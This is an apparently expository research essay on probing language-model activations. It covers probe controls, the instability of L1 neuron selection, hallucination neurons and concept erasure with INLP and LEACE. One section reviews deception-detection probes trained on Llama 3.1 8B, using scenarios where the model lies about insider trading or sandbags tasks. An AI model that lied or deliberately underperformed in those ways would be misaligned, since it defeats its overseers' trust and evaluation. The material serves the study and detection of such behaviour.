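*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. If half the states were early, and 80% of the early states and 20% of the late ones succeeded, position alone would give an AUROC of 0.80.

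One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recover position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can still learn that early states do better, but not which ones. All 50 real probes scored higher than this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position doesn't explain their success. Each control probe used the penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe. A k-sparse control probe should use neurons selected for its own labels, since neurons selected for the real labels would put it at a disadvantage.

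Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that the old debate about what a probe learns has returned in discussions of SAEs and linear representations. To rule out a probe learning the task from its labels, they train the language model itself, without a probe, using random rewards that contain no information about correct answers. They gave the same sample answers and random rewards to two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. This suggests that the two versions differed in what they could already nearly do. But the method changes the model's weights, so it can't show how a frozen layer encodes a concept. Some of the paper's most striking figures also come from the best of many runs, and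 finding the best run requires the correct answers.

The assumption behind linear probes, that concepts are encoded linearly, has received less scrutiny. Lee and colleagues find that a substantial share of papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis use it to justify linear methods instead of testing it. If a researcher chooses a linear probe on the assumption that concepts are encoded linearly, the probe's success is weak evidence that they are, unless a control or a nonlinear comparison could have come out differently.

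Controls also add noise. In the preprint *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training by testing whether a probe could distinguish benchmark items from similar unseen ones. Such a probe can exploit any difference in topic or style, so Braun subtracted an estimate of how well the probe would do at each layer from surface differences alone. One result then looked significant (p = 0.0075). But when Braun re-estimated the correction with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the results from shuffled labels. Accounting for this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun reported no verdict.

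Selectivity has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is a difference between two estimates. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control with 1,000 test examples, the standard errors are 0.7 and 1.4 points, and the standard error of the selectivity is 1.6 points if the errors are independent. Selectivity would also change somewhat with another random assignment of control labels, and one common word can account for several points, so a researcher should draw the control labels more than once.

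## Repeating the selection on new samples and datasets

The neurons selected for a small probe also depend on the sample. A researcher who repeats the selection on new data may get a probe of the same size and accuracy that uses different neurons. In that case, the probe's size may still be informative about the network, but the concept is not specific to the neurons selected the first time.

### Correlated neurons under an L1 penalty

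In the earlier example with fifty copies of a neuron, the L1 penalty gave no reason to put the weight on one copy rather than another. Real neurons are seldom exact copies, but strong correlations have a similar effect. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, which makes strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave a model together. In slides on the method, Zou lists two limitations of the L1 penalty alone: it tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the others, and it can't keep more variables than there are examples.

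The first limitation follows from the conditions that the best weights satisfy. Take the earlier objective, with penalties λ₁ Σ|w_j| and λ₂ Σ w_j². At its minimum, every neuron with a non-zero weight satisfies

Σ_i r_i h_ij = λ₁ sign(w_j) + 2λ₂ w_j

Here h_ij is neuron j's activation on example i, and r_i = y_i σ(−y_i(w·h_i + b)) is close to zero if the probe already classifies example i correctly and confidently. The sum on the left therefore measures how much neuron j could still improve predictions on examples that the probe gets wrong or classifies with low confidence.

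With only the L1 penalty, the size of this sum is exactly λ₁ for every neuron in use and at most λ₁ for the rest. Giving weight to one member of a correlated group reduces the errors that the whole group could fix, so the other members' sums often drop just below λ₁ and their weights stay at zero. Small random differences between samples determine which member gets the weight. If the classes are balanced, the first neuron to receive any weight as λ₁ falls is the one with the largest mean difference in the sample. Suppose two neurons have true mean differences of 1.00 and 0.99 standard deviations, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the second neuron will have the larger sample mean difference 36% of the time.

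The squared penalty changes this. If neurons j and k both have non-zero weights of the same sign, subtracting one condition from the other gives

w_j − w_k = (1/2λ₂) Σ_i r_i (h_ij − h_ik)

For n examples and standardised activations with correlation ρ, the size of this difference can't exceed n√(2(1 − ρ)) / 2λ₂. Perfectly correlated neurons must therefore get equal weights, and nearly identical ones get similar weights if λ₂ is large enough. With λ₂ = 0, there is no such limit.

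But a more stable selection is usually larger. An elastic net keeps all of the fifty copies, while an L1 penalty can keep just one. The elastic net's count is closer to the number of neurons that carry the signal, and the L1 count is closer to the number a probe needs.

### Agreement between repeated fits

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten that share five have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

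Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, measured how this agreement depends on the penalty and the amount of data. They trained probes to distinguish human from AI writing using the 9,216 neurons in BERT's residual stream across all 12 layers. The table gives the average similarity over 15 repeated fits for text written by GPT-2, with the average number of selected neurons in parentheses. C is the inverse of the penalty's strength.

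| C | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 (strongest penalty) | 0.46 (20) | 0.58 (70) | 0.68 (103) |
| 0.01 | 0.39 (55) | 0.51 (131) | 0.66 (183) |
| 0.02 | 0.30 (106) | 0.46 (216) | 0.57 (289) |
| 0.05 (weakest penalty) | 0.24 (204) | 0.36 (388) | 0.49 (505) |

Agreement improves with more data and with a stronger penalty, but both trends can mislead. With 500 examples and C = 0.005, no fit selected any neurons, which counts as perfect agreement. Part of the improvement with sample size also arises because larger samples from the same pool share more examples. Blicharz and Grunwald couldn't repeat the selection with 10,000 examples because a single draw used up their data. If the pool held about 10,000 examples, two random samples of 2,000 would share about a fifth of their examples, and two samples of 7,500 would share about three quarters.

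For their main results, they fitted 15 probes for each of six AI text generators and kept the neurons that appeared in at least 12 of the 15. This left 45 to 62 neurons per generator. Probes on only those neurons were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for dense probes. (Every example helped choose neurons in most of the fits, so the small probes' scores may be slightly too high.)

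Keeping only neurons that recur across fits is a sensible way to remove those selected by chance, but it can also remove informative ones. If ten neurons are interchangeable and each fit picks one of them at random, each will appear in only one or two of the 15 fits on average. The rule would then discard all ten, even though every fit used one of them.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether it is hallucinating, meaning that it is giving a plausible but false answer. For each model, they sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and used GPT-4o to mark the tokens containing the answer itself. For every neuron and token they then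 computed

CETT_j = |a_j| ‖v_j‖ / ‖W_out a‖

where v_j is the column of W_out that multiplies neuron j's activation. This is the size of the neuron's contribution relative to the layer's whole output. It discards the activation's sign and depends on every other neuron in the layer, so the resulting probe is linear in these scores but not in the activations.

Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained an L1-penalised classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. Including the other tokens as negative examples was meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model writes. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

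The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on TriviaQA and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The baseline classifiers were trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA: random (%) | TriviaQA: H-neurons (%) | Invented things: random (%) | Invented things: H-neurons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
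| Mistral 7B | 35 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-neurons beat random neurons by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA. On questions about invented things, Llama 3.1 8B's H-neurons did worse than random ones and worse than guessing, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting. The classifiers also worked on the models' base versions, with AUROCs well above chance in all six cases, so the signal was already present before instruction tuning.

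Gao and colleagues don't report a dense probe, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using so few neurons. A score of 76.9% could be close to the best possible or far below it, and the random baseline doesn't help much in telling which. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and about 35 of them are H-neurons. If each neuron's noise were independent, the earlier accuracy formula implies that about 200 random neurons would match their accuracy, and 200 is still only 0.06% of the total. Real neurons share noise, so it would probably take more, but a tiny percentage is less impressive when the total is so large.

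The number of H-neurons isn't a minimal size either, because Gao and colleagues chose the penalty that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. That performance falls if the model needs those neurons to answer questions, so the number partly reflects how large a drop the experimenters would accept.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models ran. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, meaning they more often accepted false premises, relied on misleading text, gave up correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. The increase wasn't always steady, and in Gemma 3 4B one kind of compliance rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons promote compliance in general, of which hallucination is one example.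 They describe no matching experiment with random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing any neurons.

### Five diagnostics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Their method differed somewhat from the original in using a rule-based judge of correctness and a fixed penalty. It selected only two to ten neurons per dataset.

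They proposed five tests of whether a selected set is the unique location of a signal. For Gemma, the results that concern the choice of neurons were:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a close partner outside the set | Jaccard similarity between bootstrap fits | Also ranked highly by a dense probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

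Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner, meaning an unselected neuron whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.7 in absolute value. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since independent neurons would produce partners this close only in a dataset of fewer than about 40 examples. But Cavus and colleagues don't report how many random neurons have such a partner. If most feed-forward neurons do, the result describes the network in general, not H-neurons in particular. Even then, there would have been many alternatives to the neurons selected under the L1 penalty.

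For the bootstrap test, they drew five new training sets from the original at random, with replacement, and repeated the selection on each. The similarities between the selections correspond to about six shared neurons out of ten for TriviaQA, six or seven out of eight for BioASQ, and two or three out of four for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues treat a similarity below 0.7 as a warning. The selection is still far from arbitrary, because two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one.

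The last column compares the L1 selection with an equal number of neurons that had the largest weights in a dense probe with a squared penalty. The overlap was between 0% and 25%. Near-duplicates would produce this low overlap, since they rank low in a dense probe, as the fifty copies did, so the dense ranking is not very independent of the correlation test. Blicharz and Grunwald also found little overlap between L1 selection and a ranking by each neuron's own AUROC, with similarities of 0.05 to 0.19. Some of this was due to the difference in set sizes, since a set of 70 and a set of 700 can't have a similarity above 0.1.

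Cavus and colleagues report the dense probe's ranking but not its accuracy, so even after their study the accuracy cost of H-neurons is unknown.

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron was in all three. They interpret this as a partly shared mechanism with substantial differences between datasets. But unstable selection would also reduce the overlap. If a neuron were equally useful on all three datasets and each fit had a 64% chance of selecting it (about the rate at which TriviaQA neurons recurred), it would appear in all three sets only 26% of the time. The NQ-Open set also contained only four neurons, which limited how many it could share. The similarity between the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets was 0.29, lower than the similarity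 between repeated fits on either dataset, which is better evidence of a real difference between those two datasets.

### Two doubtful comparisons

Cavus and colleagues also say they exceeded the original detection results on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For TriviaQA, they compare their "AUROC gap" of 0.311 with an original gap of 0.149. Their gap is an AUROC of 0.811 minus the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the original gap is the difference in accuracy between H-neurons (76.9%) and random neurons (62.0%). The sizes of these gaps can't be compared because they use different measures and baselines. Cavus and colleagues also attribute the original gaps to a different model family, although all three match the published results for Gemma 3 4B, the model they tested themselves.

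Accuracy allows a better comparison. Both groups trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on all three datasets. Cavus and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which equals ordinary accuracy when the test sets are balanced, as they were in the original study.

| Test set | Gao and colleagues (%) | Cavus and colleagues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 76.9 | 71.2 |
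| BioASQ | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| NQ-Open | 70.7 | 65.3 |

The new probe did worse than the original on two datasets and better on the third. It used about a quarter as many neurons, and the two groups labelled their answers differently, so this reasonably replicates the finding that a few neurons can detect hallucinations but doesn't improve on it.

In the remaining diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, doubled them, or intervened on random neurons from the same layers, then measured the share of questions the model answered correctly.

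| Model and dataset | No intervention | H-neurons at zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a statistically significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. But their McNemar's test compares suppressing H-neurons with no intervention (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma), not with suppressing random neurons. On Gemma, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only one point of the drop is specific to H-neurons. On MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as suppressing H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

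The p-values are probably too small, because the test seems to have counted each question five times. The experiment used 500 questions and five random seeds. On MedGemma, suppression changed the number of correct answers by only four or five out of 500, which could hardly give p = 0.026, so the test seems to have pooled all five runs. The runs also appear to have reused the same questions, because their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one point, while different sets of 500 questions would typically give about 2.2 points.

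Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) had already tried a similar intervention on three models, including a random-neuron control, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* Scaling the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 changed the rate of wrong answers by less than half a percentage point, and no change was significant. This counts against the idea that these few neurons cause a large share of a model's false answers. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance rather than factual accuracy.

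### Hallucination probes on other tasks

Cavus and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset, and every probe scored above chance on the other two. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the sets of neurons selected for those two datasets did not overlap, which suggests that different neurons carry some of the same signal. But its balanced accuracy there was only 54%. The probe ranked the answers fairly well but had the wrong threshold for BioASQ, so anyone using it as a detector would need some labelled BioASQ answers to reset it.

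Vaddi and Vaddi tested a wider range of tasks on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They selected neurons separately for trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a probe was tested on the kind of task used to select its neurons, and 0.563 on a different kind. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

Their tasks differ in more than subject, however. The finance task was to classify a sentence's sentiment and the code task was to detect vulnerabilities, so "hallucination" here includes any wrong answer. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to similar kinds of reasoning. Both datasets are multiple-choice, so the answer format could also explain it. Without a dense probe for comparison, we can't tell whether transfer failed because the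 probes were small or because wrong answers have no common representation across these tasks.

Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted each classifier with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, almost the same as Cavus and colleagues' figure for TriviaQA. They took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues took their own result as a sign that the neurons aren't a unique location. Both can be right, because sharing six neurons of ten is far more overlap than chance would produce, but still far from selecting the same set each time.

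### Whether small probes transfer better

A small probe may transfer better than a dense one because it has fewer opportunities to exploit accidental features of the training data, but a simple model suggests that this depends on which neurons carry the concept. Suppose a layer has one strong neuron with δ = 2 and a hundred weak ones with δ = 0.2, all with independent noise. Either the strong neuron carries the concept and the weak ones carry a shortcut, or the reverse. A shortcut is something that accompanies the concept in the training data but is unrelated to it in new data.

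| Where the concept is | Probe | Accuracy on similar data (%) | Accuracy on new data (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong neuron | One neuron | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Strong neuron | Dense | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| Weak neurons | One neuron | 84.1 | 50.0 |
| Weak neurons | Dense | 92.1 | 76.0 |

The small probe transfers better in one case and fails completely in the other. Both cases give identical scores on held-out data of the same kind, so testing on that data can't distinguish them. Selecting neurons by their usefulness on the training data doesn't help either, because a strong shortcut is as useful there as a strong concept.

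Blicharz and Grunwald provide the most direct comparison on language-model activations. They divided 11 AI text generators into five families, selected neurons using four of them, and tested the probes on the fifth.

| Held-out family | Neurons | Dense probe (%) | Small probe (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere | 119 | 88.6 | 76.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT | 91 | 98.2 | 88.8 | 9.4 |
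| Llama | 125 | 99.7 | 93.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | 106 | 96.6 | 85.6 | 11.0 |
| MPT | 110 | 99.1 | 85.7 | 13.4 |

The dense probes transferred better every time, by 10 points on average. Blicharz and Grunwald emphasise that the small probes kept 86–94% of the dense probes' accuracy. But if the test sets are balanced, guessing gives 50%, and the small probes kept 68–88% of the dense probes' accuracy above that level.

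One likely reason is that different generators leave different traces. When Blicharz and Grunwald selected neurons separately for six generators, no two sets had a similarity above 0.24, and three pairs shared no neurons. A dense probe can still use neurons that were only slightly informative about the training generators but matter for the new one. As described earlier, SAE probes often did worse than dense ones under distribution shift, whereas difference-of-means probes, which keep every neuron, transferred about as well as logistic regression.

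### Choosing components for deception probes

A much smaller probe can still transfer far better if someone knows which directions to keep. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The training data were 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses from role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. They averaged the residual stream at layer 15 over each response and computed the first 100 principal components.

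They tested the probes on three other datasets. In two of them, the model plays a trader who may have used inside information and has to report or confirm what it did. The third involves sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on some tasks. A probe on all the activations already had an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmation dataset, which left little room for improvement. The other two were harder:

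| Probe | Insider trading report (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations, trained on role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| About 15 components, chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 components, chosen without target data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 100 components, trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the second row, Yoo and Skapars used greedy search. At each step they added the component that most improved AUROC on the target dataset, and they stopped when no component raised it by more than 0.001. The search kept about 15 components for the insider trading reports, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for the easier dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data.

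Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on target examples not used in the search, so the high scores aren't simply overfitting. But they still used target labels to choose the components. Specifying which 15 of 100 components to use takes about 58 bits, so the labels could shape the probe considerably. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result an upper bound on transfer. The result shows that the role-playing data can supply good weights for the right components, but not that a researcher could find those components in advance.

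Simple rules for choosing components mostly failed. Choosing those with the largest variance did much worse than the greedy choice on both difficult datasets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe transferred no better than using all the activations. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data, then refitted the weights on the role-playing data. That worked fairly well for the insider trading reports but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, so weights fitted on the first are wrong for the second.

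To choose components without target data, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. These recovered 78% of the greedy method's improvement on the insider trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. They also did better than the 19 components with the largest variance and better than a probe on the other 81. Comparing them with many random sets of 19 would show more clearly how much the ratings contributed.

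The descriptions are plausible. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, while a component with a score of 3 mainly separated medical language from talk about projects. But all these results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

The greedy selections also overlapped very little. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, it chose 7 components for the easier dataset and about 13 or 14 for each of the other two. Only five components appeared in more than one selection, compared with an average of three or four for random sets of the same sizes, and none appeared in all three. The search may therefore have found a different set of helpful components for each dataset, rather than one small subspace for deception.

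## Removing or altering what a small probe finds

A probe can read a concept that the network never uses. Suppose an early layer writes the answer to a yes-or-no question into one coordinate of the residual stream, and every later layer gives that coordinate a weight of zero. A one-neuron probe on that coordinate would be perfectly accurate, but changing the coordinate would not affect the network's output. Such unused values are plausible because layers add to the residual stream, and erasing a harmless value would do little to reduce the training loss.

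Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in 2021 with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, they built datasets on which the task doesn't require certain linguistic features, and found that probes still detected them. For instance, if both sentences in every pair were in the past tense, tense couldn't help decide whether one followed from the other. But a network that represents which verb appeared will usually represent the verb's tense as well.

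### Three kinds of intervention

To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. There are three common ways to do this:

zeroing neurons: h′_j = 0 for every neuron j in a chosen set

projecting out a subspace: h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

shifting along a direction: h′ = h + αd

Here the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, μ is the average activation, d is a direction and α sets the strength of the push. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies the last two operations to a direction that separates languages, and compares its shifts with random shifts of the same length. The random control matters because any large enough disturbance can damage a network's output.

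Zeroing and projection test whether the network still works without a given neuron or direction. But if a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may do harm simply because later layers have never received such an input. The projection above avoids part of this problem by moving activations to their average. A shift tests whether moving activations in one direction changes the output as expected. It removes no information because it moves every example equally, so a probe with an adjusted constant would work as well as before.

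### One French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues took one feed-forward neuron that responds to French and set its activation to zero on every token. In Pythia 70M, this raised the loss on French text by 8%. In Pythia 6.9B, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

Redundancy is the obvious explanation. The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many feed-forward neurons, which is what we would expect if the number of neurons encoding a concept grew with the network. But two models can't establish a trend, and "redundancy" could mean two different things. Suppose ten neurons signal French. If later layers add up their contributions, removing one neuron does a tenth of the damage of removing all ten. If later layers need only five of the ten, removing one does no damage. Removing the neurons in groups would distinguish these cases, since only in the second would removing all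 ten do far more damage than the sum of the individual effects.

The larger model might also depend less on any explicit signal for French, because it can predict the next word well from the French words nearby. Or it might use separate neurons for different kinds of French text. A one-neuron probe could score equally well in all these cases. A search for the sparsest probe can miss redundant neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues say that finding them all requires repeated pruning. The small effects of suppressing hallucination neurons are just as hard to interpret.

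### Neurons for reading and neurons for changing

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) asked whether the best neurons for probing multilingual BERT are also the best for changing its output. They changed residual-stream neurons and counted how often the model then predicted a wrong word. They also counted how often only the intended attribute changed, as when an intervention on tense turns "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared".

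Zeroing neurons was almost useless. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the number of errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. Shifting worked much better. To change a word from one label to another, they moved each of the top k neurons by

α_j (μ′_j − μ_j)

where μ and μ′ are the average activations for the old and new labels. The factor α_j was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, with an overall error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave 0% and 1%. Anyone who tried only zeroing would have concluded that these neurons hardly mattered.

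The table shows the share of predictions that changed as intended at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much. The number of neurons shifted is in parentheses. The figures are averages over the three layers.

| Attribute | Linear-probe weights | Greedy Gaussian search | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense | 42% (57) | 34% (113) | 39% (30) |
| Spanish number | 26% (103) | 18% (93) | 33% (57) |
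| Spanish gender | 28% (77) | 24% (80) | 35% (47) |

The three methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order for probing. Ranking by mean difference usually gave the least accurate probes, but here it needed the fewest neurons and had the best results on two of the three attributes. The Gaussian search, which chose the best small sets for probing, did worst. In XLM-R, the mean difference and the linear-probe weights did about equally well, and the Gaussian search again did worst.

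The comparison favours ranking by mean difference, however, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its averages, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest gaps. For any given number of neurons, it therefore changes the activations more, which could also explain why it caused more unintended errors than the other rankings. The result shows that a neuron's usefulness to a probe is a poor guide to the effect of changing it, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies more on the neurons with large gaps.

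### Removing noun and verb directions

Hernandez and Andreas removed subspaces instead of neurons. Using their rank-limited probes, they found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of verb and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of noun. They then projected each subspace out of BERT's final layer and tested the model on sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the subject or the main verb hidden. BERT had to fill the gap with a word that agreed with the rest of the sentence, despite a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

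Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between forms such as "author" and "authors", but left it about as good as before at choosing the verb. Removing the verb subspace made it worse at choosing the verb instead. Each removal acts as a control for the other, since general damage from losing three or four dimensions should have affected both choices.

BERT also still predicted the right part of speech for the gap. The table gives the total probability it assigned to nouns in the subject's place and to verbs in the verb's place. The last two rows come from a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

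| Removed | Nouns as subject | Verbs as main verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Verb subspace, 3 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Noun subspace, 4 dimensions | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Verb information, INLP | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Noun information, INLP | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The small removals mostly affected the distinctions they targeted, whereas INLP also made BERT less likely to predict a noun or verb. This is good evidence that a probe of very low rank can find directions that affect BERT's predictions. But the directions were removed at the final layer, which is followed only by BERT's output layers, so the experiment tests whether those output layers use the directions to choose a word. It can't show that earlier layers used the same directions to work out which nouns and verbs should agree.

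### Erasing until no probe works

INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether a model uses a property, such as part of speech, to predict words. They erased the property, passed the altered activations to the model's word-prediction layer and measured how its predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses the property.

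A simpler version of the test removes only a single probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that this removes almost nothing. Jiang trained four-layer networks of five architectures, each with 128 residual-stream neurons, on tasks such as parity, where the network reports at every step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Parity is the answer these networks have to give, so a valid test should show that they need it. But projecting out a single probe's direction lowered accuracy on parity by no more than 5% in all five architectures.

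A new probe could still read the answer after the removal. In one network, Mamba, the probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after refitting. Jiang gives a two-neuron example in which the network stores a label twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first copy, projecting out its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. The network's output may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy later layers read, but the intervention has not erased y in either case.

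INLP gave the opposite result. Removing the directions it found eliminated 78% to 97% of above-chance accuracy on parity in four of the five architectures, and 46% on average in Mamba. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most about 2%. In one training run of Mamba, however, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to chance, yet the network still solved the task. The information must have survived in a form that the linear probes did not detect.

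### How many directions does erasure take?

On parity, INLP removed an average of 66 to 100 directions out of 128, depending on the architecture, with Jiang capping removals at 100. In one architecture, a new probe was still 86% accurate after 100 removals. The number of removals depends on which of several equally good probes training finds, so it doesn't show that parity has a hundred dimensions. In the example of the two copies, erasing the concept takes two rounds if each probe uses one copy, but only one round if the probe weights both copies equally.

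INLP removes the direction of the probe's weights, w, which can be quite different from the direction of the gap between the class averages, δ. If the angle between them is θ, removing w leaves a gap of length ‖δ‖ sin θ. At an angle of 80°, 98% of the gap remains. If there is little noise in the remaining directions, the next probe will be just as accurate, and the process can go on for many rounds.

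*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves that far fewer directions are enough. Under any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" half holds because averaging a predictor's scores within each class can't increase its expected loss when the loss is convex. If the class averages are equal, the averaged scores are equal too, so the averaging turns the predictor into a constant.

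Erasing a concept therefore requires removing only the differences between the class averages. For K classes, these are the K vectors μ_k − μ, where μ is the overall average. Weighted by how common each class is, they add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 directions. A yes-or-no concept needs only one, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes. Of all the linear ways to do this, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance. With two classes, its formula simplifies to

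h′ = h − δ (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter w measures how strongly the concept is present, and LEACE then subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. Applied to the earlier noise-cancelling pair, it turns y + n into n and leaves the other neuron alone, whereas INLP would remove both dimensions and everything in them.

The number of directions that INLP or LEACE removes is not the dimension of the concept. For INLP, the number depends on the probes, the noise and the stopping rule. LEACE always removes one direction for a yes-or-no concept whose class averages differ, whether the concept is parity or French. With more classes, the number LEACE removes can be informative in the same way as rank. If the seven days of the week lay on a circle, their averages would span a plane, and LEACE would remove two directions instead of the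 maximum of six.

A concept can also stay readable when the class averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance. Suppose a score is always 0 on negative examples, while on positive examples it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression would ignore the score. Yet its AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold at ½ is 95% accurate when the classes are balanced. A network's later layers are nonlinear and could use such differences. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in sequence, which they call concept scrubbing. Even this guarantees only that linear predictors fail at each layer.

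### Do probe directions make good steering directions?

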